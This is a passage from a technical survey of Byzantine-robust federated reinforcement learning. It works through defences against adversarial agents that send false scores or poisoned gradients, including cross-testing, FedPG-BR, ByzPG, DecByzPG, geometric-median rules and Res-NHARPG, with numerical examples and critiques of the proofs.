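A larger lie would close the gap, and nothing in the printed algorithm stops an agent from reporting −100. With 12 agents, this would lower the average return reported for an honest policy to about −8.6 and make the adversary's policy look like the best in the federation. One false report can distort the mean of the reports, just as one malicious update can distort the mean of the updates. The server could reject impossible returns, or it could use the median of the reports, which would be 0.5 in this example whatever the liar sent.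 But a median would also overlook a policy that fails in only a minority of honest environments.

Colluding adversaries could do more damage, because they can recognise one another's parameters. Suppose they report 1 for an accomplice's policy and −1 for everyone else's, with the true scores as before. With four adversaries among 12 agents, the honest average is −0.05 and the adversarial average is −0.09, so the two groups are almost impossible to separate. With five, the honest average falls to −0.18 and the adversarial average rises to 0.05, so the server would rank the adversaries above the honest majority. Anwar and Raychowdhury tested only one adversary at a time.

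An adversary could also earn a good record before attacking. The maze agents train alone for 600 episodes, which allows 75 tests per policy, and the server keeps all the results in one running average. If an adversary behaves honestly throughout this period and scores 0.5 on each test, then sends policies that score −0.5, its average would take 33 more tests to fall below a threshold of 0.2. At one test every eight episodes, that is 264 of the remaining 400 episodes. Giving recent tests more weight would expose the change sooner, but would also make the average noisier and put more honest agents under suspicion.

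Even an agent that follows the protocol can report false scores. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) considers an attacker who buys a device that belongs to the federation and feeds false signals to its sensors. The device would learn a bad policy from these signals and give false scores to the good policies it received for testing. The paper's defence avoids false scores because the server runs the tests.

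### What cross-testing costs honest agents

The delay before sharing is the largest drawback that may not show up in the final scores. The maze agents learn alone for 600 of their 1,000 episodes and the drones for 1,000 of their 4,000. During this time, they get none of the linear speedup that federation is meant to provide. If plain averaging reached a good policy in the maze by episode 500, ComA-FedRL would not yet have begun sharing, but both systems might have the same score at episode 1,000.

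Shortening the solo period would make the tests less informative. Early in training, honest policies are close to random, so they score little better than a poisoned policy. The right length depends on how fast an agent learns alone. Tasks that are hard to learn alone need the longest solo period, and these are also the tasks where collaboration is most valuable.

Running one test episode for every eight training episodes also adds at least 12.5 per cent to the number of episodes each agent runs during the solo period, or 125 extra flights per drone. Anwar and Raychowdhury don't state whether their episode totals include the tests.

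A failed test flight does no damage in a simulator, but on real equipment each test lets a policy from an unknown, possibly adversarial source control an honest agent's machine. An adversary could submit a policy that steers a drone into a wall before the server receives any scores. Hospitals could not ethically test a treatment policy from an unknown source on patients, so they would have to estimate its return from old records. Anwar and Raychowdhury don't test such estimates.

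Cross-testing also gives an agent a complete copy of another agent's policy, whereas in ordinary federated training it sees only what the server returns after merging. The copy may reveal something about the other agent's environment, and it gives an adversary better information for later attacks. In the optimised attack on Fan and colleagues' filter, adversaries did far more harm when they could see every agent's update. Cross-testing is also incompatible with secure aggregation, because the server has to handle each policy separately.

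Cross-testing also disadvantages honest agents in unusual environments. A maze policy is a table with separate entries for each pattern of neighbouring cells, so an agent learns nothing about patterns that its own maze lacks and may act at random when it meets them elsewhere. If its average falls below the threshold, the server slows it, and the shared policy loses experience that no other agent can supply. Heterogeneity affects other defences too, but cross-testing directly penalises a policy for not transferring.

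An agent in a difficult environment is not penalised for that difficulty, because its policy is also tested in other, easier environments. Rules that weight agents by the returns they earn in their own environments do penalise it. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Easy Clients* that a robot in an open aisle keeps earning a high return long after it has stopped learning anything new, so return-based weights favour it over a robot that is still improving in a cluttered room. Their alternative, FedDIA, weights each robot by how much its local training improved the shared policy, with a bonus if the shared policy initially did badly in that robot's environment. With eight robots in different environments, FedDIA reached a mean success rate of 75.5 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for the best other federated method.

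### When agents report their own scores

Self-reported scores avoid the exposure of cross-testing but let an adversary choose its own score. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) use self-reported scores in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*. They train four agents to protect microgrids, which are local electricity networks that can disconnect from their neighbours, against falsified meter readings. Each agent adjusts power lines, batteries and exchanges with its neighbours, and decides when to disconnect.

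After each round, an agent uploads the change to the shared part of its neural network, its own mean reward R and a quality score q. The score is high when the agent catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The server first applies a trimmed mean with f = 1. It also gives agent i the weight

wᵢ = Rᵢqᵢ / (R₁q₁ + R₂q₂ + R₃q₃ + R₄q₄)

so that an agent with many false alarms should have less influence. But the printed formula multiplies every weight by the same trimmed mean. Since the weights sum to 1, they cancel, and the result is the trimmed mean whatever scores the agents send. The experiments list the two rules separately with different results, so the program probably applies the weights in some other way.

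The reported rewards don't favour the new rule. The two test systems use networks with 30 and 118 connection points, called buses.

| Rule | Reward, 30 buses | Reward, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,797.3 | 1,083.2 |
| Median | 1,783.3 | 929.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,767.7 | 1,099.7 |
| Krum | 1,818.1 | 1,114.3 |
| Reward-weighted rule | 1,807.3 | 979.5 |

The reward-weighted rule earns 0.6 per cent more reward than plain averaging on the smaller networks and 9.6 per cent less on the larger ones. Krum has the highest reward on both. Peivand and Nosratabadi don't say whether this comparison includes poisoned updates. It probably doesn't, because plain averaging does so well, and in that case 9.6 per cent is what the rule loses on the larger networks when no one attacks. They report a single figure per rule with no spread, so the size of this loss is very uncertain.

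Peivand and Nosratabadi also report that, under poisoning, aggregation error was 98.62 per cent lower than with plain averaging. This error is the distance between the combined update and an honest reference, and it does not measure how well the resulting policy runs a microgrid. The false updates' distance from the reference was about 22 to 131 times the length of a typical honest update. Vectors of that size are easy to exclude, and the trimmed mean would remove a single one without any scores. The convergence guarantee they cite requires fewer than a quarter of the agents to be adversarial, so it does not cover even one adversary among four agents.

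If the program does apply the weights to individual updates, an adversary could gain a lot of influence by reporting false scores. Suppose three honest agents each report a reward of 1,000 and a quality of 0.6. An adversary that reports the same reward but a perfect quality of 1 raises its weight from 25 to 36 per cent. If it also reports a reward of 10,000, its weight rises to 85 per cent. Trimming before weighting would limit what it could do with that weight, but Peivand and Nosratabadi don't test false scores. The quality score might also be hard for honest agents to compute outside a simulator, because it requires knowing which meter readings were false.

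FedDIA has a similar weakness, even though its scores are fairer to honest robots. An adversary could report a terrible return before training and an excellent one afterwards. FedDIA rescales all improvements to between 0 and 1, so one huge false improvement would push every honest robot's improvement close to 0. With the difficulty bonus and the weighting formula's temperature both set to 1, one lying robot among eight would get e²/(e² + 7), or 51 per cent, of the total weight. Tun and colleagues report that FedDIA keeps its advantage with one defective robot, but a defective robot that reports its poor results truthfully is much easier to discount than one that lies.

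The server can compute part of the score itself. *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, 2026) studies five dairy farms that share a grid connection. A coordinator observes how much power all the farms draw and assigns each a share of any overload, so a farm can't avoid its share by reporting that it caused none. Each farm still reports its own reward, and the experiments include no adversaries.

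Their preferred rule subtracts each farm's overload penalty from its reward, then subtracts the lowest result from all five. The lowest-scoring farm therefore gets almost no weight, even when every farm is honest and the differences are tiny. Scores of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 give weights of roughly 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the same as scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Haider and Mason do report the spread over five seeds, and for another of their rules the mean reward was −15.99 with a standard deviation of 10.68. If the rewards of Peivand and Nosratabadi's system vary anywhere near as much, the five rules cannot be ranked from a single figure for each.

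False scores do less harm if the server also checks whether an agent's update agrees with the others. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a test of this in supervised learning, where 200 participants trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Forty per cent of them sent nearly reversed updates and claimed errors up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The false claims slightly raised the weight given to their updates in the early rounds, but it still fell to zero because the updates pointed the wrong way. This happened at about round 28 instead of round 22. The test left out claims more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average, assuming a simple filter would catch them. In reinforcement learning, honest returns can differ far more, so a filter loose enough to admit every honest agent would also admit larger false claims.

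## Discarding gradients that lie too far from the rest

A server can also check for false updates without having agents run each other's policies. If all agents act in copies of the same environment, their gradients estimate the same quantity. Gradients from honest agents should therefore lie close together, and the server can discard those that lie far from the rest. Fan and colleagues use this idea in FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience). It tolerates any share of adversarial agents below half, but requires a known bound on how far apart honest gradients can be.

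### Where the distance limit comes from

Each agent sends a gradient averaged over B trajectories. Fan and colleagues assume that a single trajectory's gradient is never further than a known distance σ from the true gradient. An average of B such gradients is usually much closer. Pinelis' inequality, which bounds the length of a sum of random vectors, gives a distance that all the honest averages respect at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

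distance from the true gradient ≤ σ√(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2N/δ)

Two honest gradients are then at most twice as far apart, which gives the filter its limit:

D = 2σ√(V/B)

With N = 5, B = 100, σ = 4 and δ = 0.05, V is about 10.6 and D is about 2.6. The server also has a wider fallback limit of 2σ, which is 8 here, for the rare rounds in which an honest gradient lies further out. If σ is correct, no two honest gradients can be more than 2σ apart.

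### Finding a centre

The server can't measure distances from the mean, which a false gradient could drag anywhere, so it works in four steps:

1. It lists every gradient that has more than half of all the gradients, itself included, within D. Since fewer than half the agents are adversarial, every listed gradient is near at least one honest gradient.
2. It averages the listed gradients and takes the one nearest to that average as the centre.
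3. It keeps every gradient within D of the centre.
4. If it has kept fewer than (1 − α)N gradients, it starts again with the wider limit, 2σ.

It then averages the gradients it has kept. The α in step 4 is the declared budget.

Suppose agents 1 to 4 are honest and send (2, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), while agent 5 sends (−13, −13). The honest gradients are at most about 2.2 apart, so each has four gradients within 2.6, counting itself, while agent 5's has only itself. The four listed gradients average (2, 2), which is agent 1's gradient, so that becomes the centre. The server has the minimum of four gradients it needs with a declared budget of one adversary, so it uses their mean, (2, 2). The mean of all five would have been (−1, −1), which points the opposite way.

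The next table repeats the calculation with an unlucky agent 4, a subtler agent 5, or both.

| Agent 4 sends | Agent 5 sends | Agents kept | Server's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (−13, −13) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 3) | (0.2, 0.2) | all five | (1.64, 1.64) |
| (−1, 4) | (−13, −13) | 1, 2, 3, 4, with the wider limit | (1.5, 2.25) |
| (−1, 4) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1, 2, 3, 5 | (1.8, 1.3) |

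When agent 5 sends (0.2, 0.2), it passes the filter but moves the average by only about 0.5. When agent 4's gradient lies far from the rest by chance and agent 5's attack is crude, the server is left with three gradients, switches to the wider limit and recovers agent 4's. In the last row, the server rejects agent 4's gradient again but keeps agent 5's as the fourth, so it never tries the wider limit. Fan and colleagues write that the two limits together ensure that honest gradients are "never filtered out". The last row is a counterexample, because the server counts the gradients it keeps but can't tell which agents are honest.

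The wider limit can also fail by itself. Suppose σ = 1 and the true gradient is 0 in one dimension. Four honest agents send 1, 1, 1 and −1, and three adversaries send 1.3, 3 and 3. Every gradient has a majority of the seven within 2 of it, and the mean of all seven is 1.33, so 1.3 becomes the centre. The honest −1 is 2.3 away, so the server discards it. Fan and colleagues assume in their proof that the centre lies within σ of the true gradient, but here it is 1.3σ away. The supervised-learning proof that they adapted allows the centre to be up to 3σ from the true gradient and keeps every gradient within 4σ of the centre. Returning to those looser distances would probably repair the argument but make the constants larger.

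### Several policy updates from one batch

The filtered average, μ, could serve for a single policy update. FedPG-BR uses it for several. At each inner step, the server runs its own current policy for a small batch of b trajectories and moves the parameters in the direction

v = average of [ g(τ | θₙ) − w · g(τ | θ₀) ] + μ

Here g(τ | θ) is the gradient computed from trajectory τ, θ₀ is the policy that began the round and θₙ is the current one. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. Both of its terms use the same trajectories, so much of their noise cancels as long as the two policies are similar. The trajectories come from θₙ, so the old policy's term is multiplied by the importance weight w = p(τ | θ₀)/p(τ | θₙ). A trajectory twice as likely under the current policy as under the old one gets a weight of 1/2. At the first inner step the two policies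 are identical, so the bracket is zero and v equals μ.

The server draws the number of inner steps at random, with an average of B/b. In the Half Cheetah runs, B was about 48 and b was 16, so there were about three steps per round. The server therefore collects about as many trajectories as one agent does. An error that gets past the filter also affects every inner step, because μ stays in the formula until the next round.

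### What the theorem guarantees

After T rounds, FedPG-BR returns the policy from a round chosen at random. Fan and colleagues bound the expected squared length of its gradient by the sum of three terms:

2Ψ(J⋆ − J₀)/(T·B^(1/3)) + 8σ²/((1 − α)²NB) + 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²B)

J⋆ is the best attainable return, J₀ is the return of the initial policy, and Ψ is a constant that depends on how sharply the return can curve. The first term shrinks as training continues, the second is the noise left after averaging, and the third comes from the adversaries. The later version of the paper includes a correction that multiplies the whole sum by four.

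The proof assumes a known σ, identical environments, smooth policies, importance weights with bounded variance, inner batches of one trajectory, and a δ of at most 1/(5NB).

To bring the sum down to ε, B has to be of order 1/(εN) for the noise term and α²/ε for the adversarial one. The number of rounds is then of order 1/(εB^(1/3)). Multiplying B by the number of rounds gives the order of the number of trajectories each agent needs:

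1/(ε^(5/3)N^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

Without adversaries, only the first part remains. It falls as agents are added, but more slowly than under linear speedup. With eight times as many agents, each needs a quarter as many trajectories rather than an eighth.

For a fixed α, the adversarial part doesn't shrink as the federation grows. Ignoring constants, it equals what each agent would need in a clean federation of 1/α² agents. With 30 per cent adversaries that is about 11 agents, so even a federation of thousands has no better guarantee than about 11 honest agents would have. Fan and colleagues call this part unavoidable but don't prove a lower bound to support that.

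The constants are also large. The adversarial term in the bound is 12α²NV times the noise term. With ten agents, three adversaries, batches of 48 and the largest δ that the theorem permits, this ratio is about 230. The theorem only covers convergence to a stationary point, and guaranteeing a near-optimal policy requires further assumptions.

### What the filter does when no one attacks

Fan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the filter has no effect on convergence when α is 0. The formula compares upper bounds, which can't show how two systems actually perform, but the algorithm supports a more direct argument. If every agent is honest and σ is correct, all N gradients lie within D of one another in at least a fraction 1 − δ of rounds. In those rounds, the server keeps them all and computes the plain average, whatever its declared budget. With ten agents and batches of 48, the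 theorem's δ is at most 1/2,400. By comparison, a trimmed mean discards honest values in every round.

This argument fails if σ is too small. In the last row of the table, suppose agent 5 is honest and had a poor batch. The mean of the five honest gradients is (1.24, 1.84), but the server discards agent 4's gradient and uses (1.8, 1.3). With a declared budget of f, the server can drop up to f honest gradients in this way without trying the wider limit. If σ is so small that no gradient has a majority even within the wider limit, the server has no centre to choose, and the printed algorithm does not cover that case.

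σ is hard to set when rewards are rare. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 reaches a reward and produces a gradient of length 100, while the rest produce almost nothing. The true gradient then has a length of about 0.1. With ten agents and batches of 48, at least one agent finds the reward in 38 per cent of rounds, and usually only one does. That agent's average gradient has a length of about 2. If σ were estimated from ordinary trajectories, the server would discard this gradient, the only informative one. A σ that satisfies the assumption has to be about 100. D is then about 134, so the server would accept false gradients more than a thousand times as long as the true one.

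The experiments don't follow the theorem closely. They use σ = 0.06 for Cart Pole, 0.07 for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and 0.9 for Half Cheetah. Fan and colleagues say only that the server estimated these values. They set δ to 0.6, so the first limit is guaranteed to cover every honest gradient in only 40 per cent of rounds. On Half Cheetah this makes D about 0.69, whereas the theorem requires at least 1.2. With ten agents on Cart Pole, the theorem's conditions can all hold only if each batch has at least 20 trajectories, but the runs used 12 to 20. Pinelis' inequality is conservative, so the filter may have kept honest gradients far more often than 40 per cent suggests, but the published results give no count of discarded ones.

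### The experiments of Fan and colleagues

The runs without attackers tested FedPG-BR with 1, 3 and 10 agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Half Cheetah. Each agent collected up to 5,000 trajectories on Cart Pole and 10,000 on the other two tasks. With one agent, FedPG-BR did about as well as SVRPG, an earlier single-agent method with similar inner steps, and both beat the basic policy gradient. Three agents learned markedly faster than one, and ten learned faster still. No run used plain averaging with ten honest agents, so the experiments don't measure how much the defence hurts performance when no one attacks.

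In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were adversarial. They sent random vectors, acted at random in the environment, or multiplied their correct gradient by −2.5. If every correct gradient were the same vector g, the plain average under this last attack would be (7g − 7.5g)/10 = −0.05g, a very small step in the wrong direction. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, both random actions and reversed gradients stopped the undefended federations from converging. FedPG-BR beat a single agent under every attack on all three tasks and performed nearly as well as it did with ten honest agents.

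Two further tests used colluding adversaries. One attack was designed against this filter and did little harm. In it, the three adversaries average their own correct gradients to estimate the true one. They take half the largest distance between their gradients as a spread s, and all send a vector 3s away from the mean. There is no record of how often the filter accepted these vectors. The paper writes the attack as adding the number 3s to a vector. If the program adds 3s to every parameter, the vector would be about 20 times farther from the mean, because the Cart Pole network has roughly 390 parameters, and the filter would easily catch it.

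The other test used an attack from supervised learning that moves false updates away from the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation, in this case 0.18, so that they look like ordinary noise. With three adversaries in ten, this would shift a plain average by only about 0.05 standard deviations per round. FedPG-BR was barely affected, but plain averaging was not run under the same attack, so it is unclear whether a defence was needed. The later optimised attack that defeated FedPG-BR on Cart Pole was a much harder test.

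### Doing without a known σ

Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, object that FedPG-BR's guarantee can't be fairly compared with those of undefended methods, because FedPG-BR needs a hard limit on every trajectory's error and the undefended methods don't. Their replacement, ByzPG, assumes instead that the squared error is at most σ² on average, which allows an occasional extreme trajectory. The server doesn't need to know σ, because it compares the gradients only with one another. ByzPG still assumes identical environments and importance weights of limited variance.

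At each update, with a small probability p, the server asks all the agents for gradients from large batches and combines them with a robust aggregation rule. Otherwise it runs a small batch in its own environment and corrects its previous estimate, using reweighted trajectories as FedPG-BR does. The agents don't contribute to these small updates because, in Jordan and colleagues' analysis, the bias from filtering would outweigh the benefit of extra data.

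The robust rule can be the geometric median with *bucketing*. The server shuffles the gradients into small groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. With 100 agents and a declared budget of 12 adversaries, each group has four members. At most 12 of the 25 groups contain an adversary, so most group averages come only from honest agents. Averaging four gradients also halves their typical error.

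Jordan and colleagues use ε for the length of the gradient, while Fan and colleagues use it for the squared length. The table uses squared length throughout and gives the order of the number of trajectories per agent, without constants.

| | FedPG-BR | ByzPG | DecByzPG (no server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With α = 0 | 1/(N^(2/3)ε^(5/3)) | 1/(Nε^(3/2)) | 1/(Nε^(3/2)) |
| Added when α > 0 | α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3) | α^(1/2)/(N^(1/2)ε^(3/2)) | α^(3/2)/ε² + α^(1/2)/(Nε²) + α^(1/2)/(N^(1/2)ε^(3/2)) |
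| Adversaries tolerated | under 1/2 | under 1/2 | under 1/4 |

ByzPG achieves linear speedup when α = 0. The adversarial term in its guarantee also keeps shrinking as agents join, so the floor in FedPG-BR's guarantee comes from that method or its analysis and isn't a general limit.

However, α in these formulas is an upper limit on the share of adversaries, so the α = 0 row applies to an operator who declares that there are none. Allowing for f adversaries multiplies ByzPG's guaranteed number of trajectories by about 1 + √f, ignoring constants. For f = 3 that is 2.7, even if all the agents turn out to be honest. This is an upper bound, and the number actually needed without an attack may be much lower, but the geometric median differs from the plain average in most clean rounds, while FedPG-BR with a correct σ rarely does.

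### Removing the server

Every method so far depends on a server that nobody has compromised. In DecByzPG, the decentralised version, each agent acts as its own server, applying the robust rule to the gradients it receives from all the others and updating its own copy of the policy. This lets an adversarial agent send one gradient to half the agents and a different one to the rest. Honest agents' policies would then diverge, and gradients computed at different policies would no longer estimate the same thing.

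Jordan and colleagues add an agreement step after every update. Each agent sends its parameters to all the others, then uses minimum diameter averaging to replace its own with the mean of the tightest group it has received, and this is repeated κ times. The analysis requires the κ repetitions to shrink the largest gap between the parameters of the good agents, a large subset of the honest ones, by a factor of 2^κ, so ten repetitions would shrink it about a thousandfold. The average must also move by no more than a constant multiple of the original gap, or the agents could agree on a bad policy. Because the good agents are not necessarily all the honest ones, a few honest agents with unlucky gradients may fall outside the guarantee.

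Searching for the tightest group is manageable in a small federation. With 13 agents, three of them adversarial, there are 286 groups of ten to compare. For larger federations, Jordan and colleagues describe a shortcut in which each agent averages the vectors nearest to its own. This lowers the tolerated share of adversaries from a quarter to a fifth, a limit that three in 13 slightly exceeds.

Reaching agreement without a server takes many more messages. With a server, 13 agents exchange 26 messages per update, one each way per agent. If DecByzPG repeats its agreement step κ = 10 times, it needs 156 messages for the gradients and 1,560 for the agreement, 66 times as many in total. Each message contains a full vector of parameters, so a network with a million four-byte parameters requires nearly 7 gigabytes per update, compared with about 0.1 gigabytes using a server. Jordan and colleagues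 prove that κ needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of agents N, the batch size and 1/ε, but each repetition still takes about N² messages.

The guarantee is weaker too. At a fixed α, the term α^(3/2)/ε² doesn't shrink as more agents join, and for small ε it exceeds the 1/ε^(3/2) that one agent needs when learning alone with the method underlying DecByzPG. With three adversaries in 13, this happens when ε is below about 0.012, again ignoring constants. The theorem alone therefore doesn't justify joining for honest agents that want high accuracy. The proof also assumes that messages arrive on time and that an adversarial agent cannot corrupt its own stored parameters. Without the second assumption, an agent that misbehaved in one round and recovered in the next would bring its corrupted policy back into the honest group.

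The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Without attackers, 13 agents learned faster than five on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and five faster than one. In the attacked runs, three of the 13 agents were adversaries, the most that the guarantee allows. They acted at random, sent large random vectors, or chose vectors that brought the average of all gradients close to zero. Under all three attacks, DecByzPG did better than a single agent and nearly as well as plain averaging without attackers. This last gap is the sum of the performance that the defence loses when no one attacks and the further loss caused by the attack, so both were probably small. Ten training runs per setting are too few to rule out a loss of several per cent.

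In Jordan and colleagues' runs, random actions barely affected plain averaging on Cart Pole, but the same attack stopped learning in Fan and colleagues' tests. Jordan and colleagues used a slightly smaller share of adversaries, a different underlying method and a learning rate five times as high. Any of these could explain the difference, so one undefended run is weak evidence of how dangerous an attack is in general.

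### When honest agents have different aims

All these methods rely on honest agents pursuing the same objective. Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026), in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, consider rival companies that use drones to provide communication and computing in remote or disaster-stricken areas. The companies compete in auctions for each group of users, while a satellite filters and combines their policy updates. A company has a motive to sabotage the shared policy if its rivals depend on that policy. But each company has its own costs and maximises its own profit, so even honest updates may point in different directions. A fixed distance limit could therefore exclude a company merely for having unusual costs.

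Yang and colleagues use a "dynamic filtering mechanism" to guard against transmission errors and malicious companies, and report better service and robustness than their baselines in simulation. A limit based on the current spread of updates does not require fixing σ in advance, but adversaries can influence the spread. Suppose a server accepts any update whose distance from the median is at most twice the median distance. Three honest agents send 1, 2 and 3, and two colluding agents both send 7. The median is 3 and the median distance from it is 2, so the limit is 4. Both false updates pass, and the average rises from 2 to 4, higher than anything an honest agent sent.

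## Robust averages that still reach a near-optimal policy

A server can avoid setting a distance limit by replacing the mean of the gradients with a robust rule such as the geometric median. On its own, such a rule leads only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. Ganesh and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal policy, but each agent has to refine its gradient estimate over many rounds before the server combines the estimates. The family of policies also has to meet conditions that ordinary neural networks can fail.

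### The geometric median by itself

Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, have the server step along the geometric median of the agents' gradients in every round. If fewer than half the agents are adversarial, then with high probability the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over K rounds, is at most

A/K + 2C²s² + 2h²

Here A depends on the initial policy and the smoothness of the loss, s limits the error of one honest agent's gradient, and h is the error from cutting trajectories short. C is the geometric median's error factor, which exceeds 6 when two of five agents are adversarial. (The printed theorem has C instead of C², but the lemma behind it gives the square.)

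Only the A/K term shrinks as training continues. To reduce the rest, each agent has to collect larger batches and longer trajectories. Adding agents doesn't help, because s is the error of a single agent's gradient. The theorem therefore gives no linear speedup, and it doesn't bound how far the return is from the best attainable.

Singh and Tali prove in *Geometric Median Based Fed REINFORCE* that each update improves the policy with high probability if the step size is right and the batches are large enough. The required batch size is inversely proportional to the squared length of the median gradient. In the earlier example of a two-action policy stuck on a plateau, the slope was 0.0004, compared with 2.25 at the steepest point, so each agent would need about 30 million times as many trajectories on the plateau as it would there.

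Cao and Lai tested five agents, two of them adversarial, on a task in which each agent steers towards its own landmark. The adversaries sent reversed or random gradients. Plain averaging failed under both attacks, and the geometric median earned a higher average reward. They ran no tests without attackers. The proof treats each agent's gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, as an estimate of the whole team's gradient. That is reasonable when all agents have the same loss, but in this task each agent had a different goal.

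A median can also miss the optimum when every agent is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes simple problems with skewed noise in which plain averaging finds the optimum but the geometric median, coordinate-wise median and Krum do not.

### Measuring a rule by its worst error

Ganesh and colleagues prove one theorem for many rules at once, using a definition from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient if, for any N vectors and any group of N − f of them,

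distance from the output to the group's mean ≤ λ × largest distance between two members of the group

The server doesn't know which agents are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of that size. If the honest vectors lie within 3 units of one another and λ is 0.5, adversaries can move the output at most 1.5 units from the honest mean, however long their own vectors are. If all honest agents send the same vector, the rule must return it. No rule can have a λ below f/(N − f).

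Six rules meet the definition: minimum diameter averaging, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, Krum with its adjusted number of neighbours, and the *mean around the median*. The last rule averages the N − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. The table gives the proven values of λ for 100 agents and a policy with at least 400 parameters.

| Rule | f = 0 | f = 10 | f = 30 |
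|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Mean around the median | 0 | 4.2 | 14.3 |
| Geometric median | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Krum | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

Ganesh and colleagues classify the top three rules as optimal because their λ is proportional to f/(N − f). For the trimmed mean and the mean around the median, however, λ also contains a factor Δ, the smaller of √d and 2√(N − f), where d is the number of parameters. Δ is a small constant when there are few parameters, but with a neural network it grows with the number of agents, and the trimmed mean's λ at f = 10 is no better than the geometric median's. Of the three, only minimum diameter averaging has a λ that stays proportional to f/(N − f), and finding its tightest group exactly is computationally infeasible with 100 agents.

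Later work improves these constants. *Fixing by Mixing* compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest vectors instead of the largest gap between them, and proves a bound for the trimmed mean that does not depend on the number of parameters. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the exact constants. Since the variance is at most half the square of the largest gap, these constants correspond to a λ of about 0.65 for f = 10 and 2.0 for f = 30.

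*Fixing by Mixing* also repairs the median rules and Krum with a step called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying the robust rule, the server replaces each vector with the mean of its N − f nearest vectors, counting itself. In the earlier example, four honest agents sent (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), and an adversary sent (42, −38). With f = 1, mixing turns every honest vector into (2, 2) and the adversary's into (12.25, −8.25). The coordinate-wise median is then (2, 2), compared with (3, 1) without mixing. *Fixing by Mixing* tests this step on image classification, where honest gradients are usually less noisy than in reinforcement learning.

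### Bringing honest estimates together

A small λ is of little use if honest agents disagree widely, because the permitted error is λ times their disagreement. Momentum reduces that disagreement by having each agent send a running average of its past gradients, in which much of the noise cancels. In the image-classification experiments of *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, robust rules and momentum worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks. But a running average lags behind the current gradient, because its older gradients come from earlier policies.

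Ganesh and colleagues correct for this lag in their algorithm, Res-NHARPG (resilient normalised Hessian-aided recursive policy gradient). In round t, each agent updates its estimate d of the gradient:

new d = (1 − 1/t) · (old d + correction) + (1/t) · g

Here g is the gradient from one new trajectory. To compute the correction, the agent picks a random point between the last two policies, samples a second trajectory there and uses it to estimate how much the gradient has changed. The estimate requires only the product of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return, and the latest change in parameters. Standard software can compute this product without storing the matrix. Unlike FedPG-BR, the method uses no importance weights and needs no trajectories from the server.

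Suppose that in round 10 the true gradient falls from 5.0 to 4.8. An agent's old estimate is 5.3, which a correction of −0.2 brings to 5.1, and its new trajectory gives 3.8. The new estimate is 0.9 × 5.1 + 0.1 × 3.8 = 4.97, an error of 0.17. Without the correction it would be 5.15, an error of 0.35, about twice as large.

After t rounds, an agent's error is the average of t separate errors, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√t. After 100 rounds, honest agents' estimates are about ten times closer together than gradients from single trajectories, so adversaries can mislead the server by only about a tenth as much. Their influence therefore fades during training even though λ stays the same.

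The proof needs a bound on the largest error among the honest agents. The 2022 analysis bounded it by the sum of every agent's error, so the required number of trajectories included a factor of N − f. Ganesh and colleagues show that large errors are rare enough to replace this factor with log(N − f). With 90 honest agents, the factor falls from 90 to about 4.5.

Finally, the server normalises the combined estimate and moves the policy a preset distance along it, so adversaries can change a step's direction but not its length.

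### When a small gradient means a good policy

The conditions on the policy family lead to an inequality between the size of the gradient and the distance from the best return:

J⋆ − J(θ) ≤ (G/μ) · ‖∇J(θ)‖ + √b/(1 − γ)

G, μ and b each come from one condition. If G/μ is moderate and b is small, a policy with a small gradient must have a return close to the best.

*Expressiveness* determines b. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state. A suitable weighted sum of the components of ∇ log π(a | s) has to approximate these advantages with a mean squared error of at most b in the situations that an optimal policy encounters. A policy that stores a separate score for every state and action has b = 0. Ganesh and colleagues cite evidence that b is very small for rich neural networks, but a small network may not be able to represent good behaviour.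 More training does not remove the resulting error. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the last term is 0.1/0.01 = 10. If rewards are at most 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee still allows a shortfall from the optimum of a tenth of that maximum.

*Sensitivity* determines μ. Every change of parameters must alter the action probabilities by at least a minimum amount. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures this sensitivity, must be at least μ for all parameter settings. In the plateau example at θ = −10, the sensitivity is only about 0.000045 and the slope is about 0.0004. With G = 1 and b = 0, the inequality allows a gap of 0.0004/0.000045, or about 9, which matches the true gap. The small slope is no evidence of a good policy here because the sensitivity is also tiny. As θ falls further, the sensitivity approaches zero, so no positive μ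 covers every setting.

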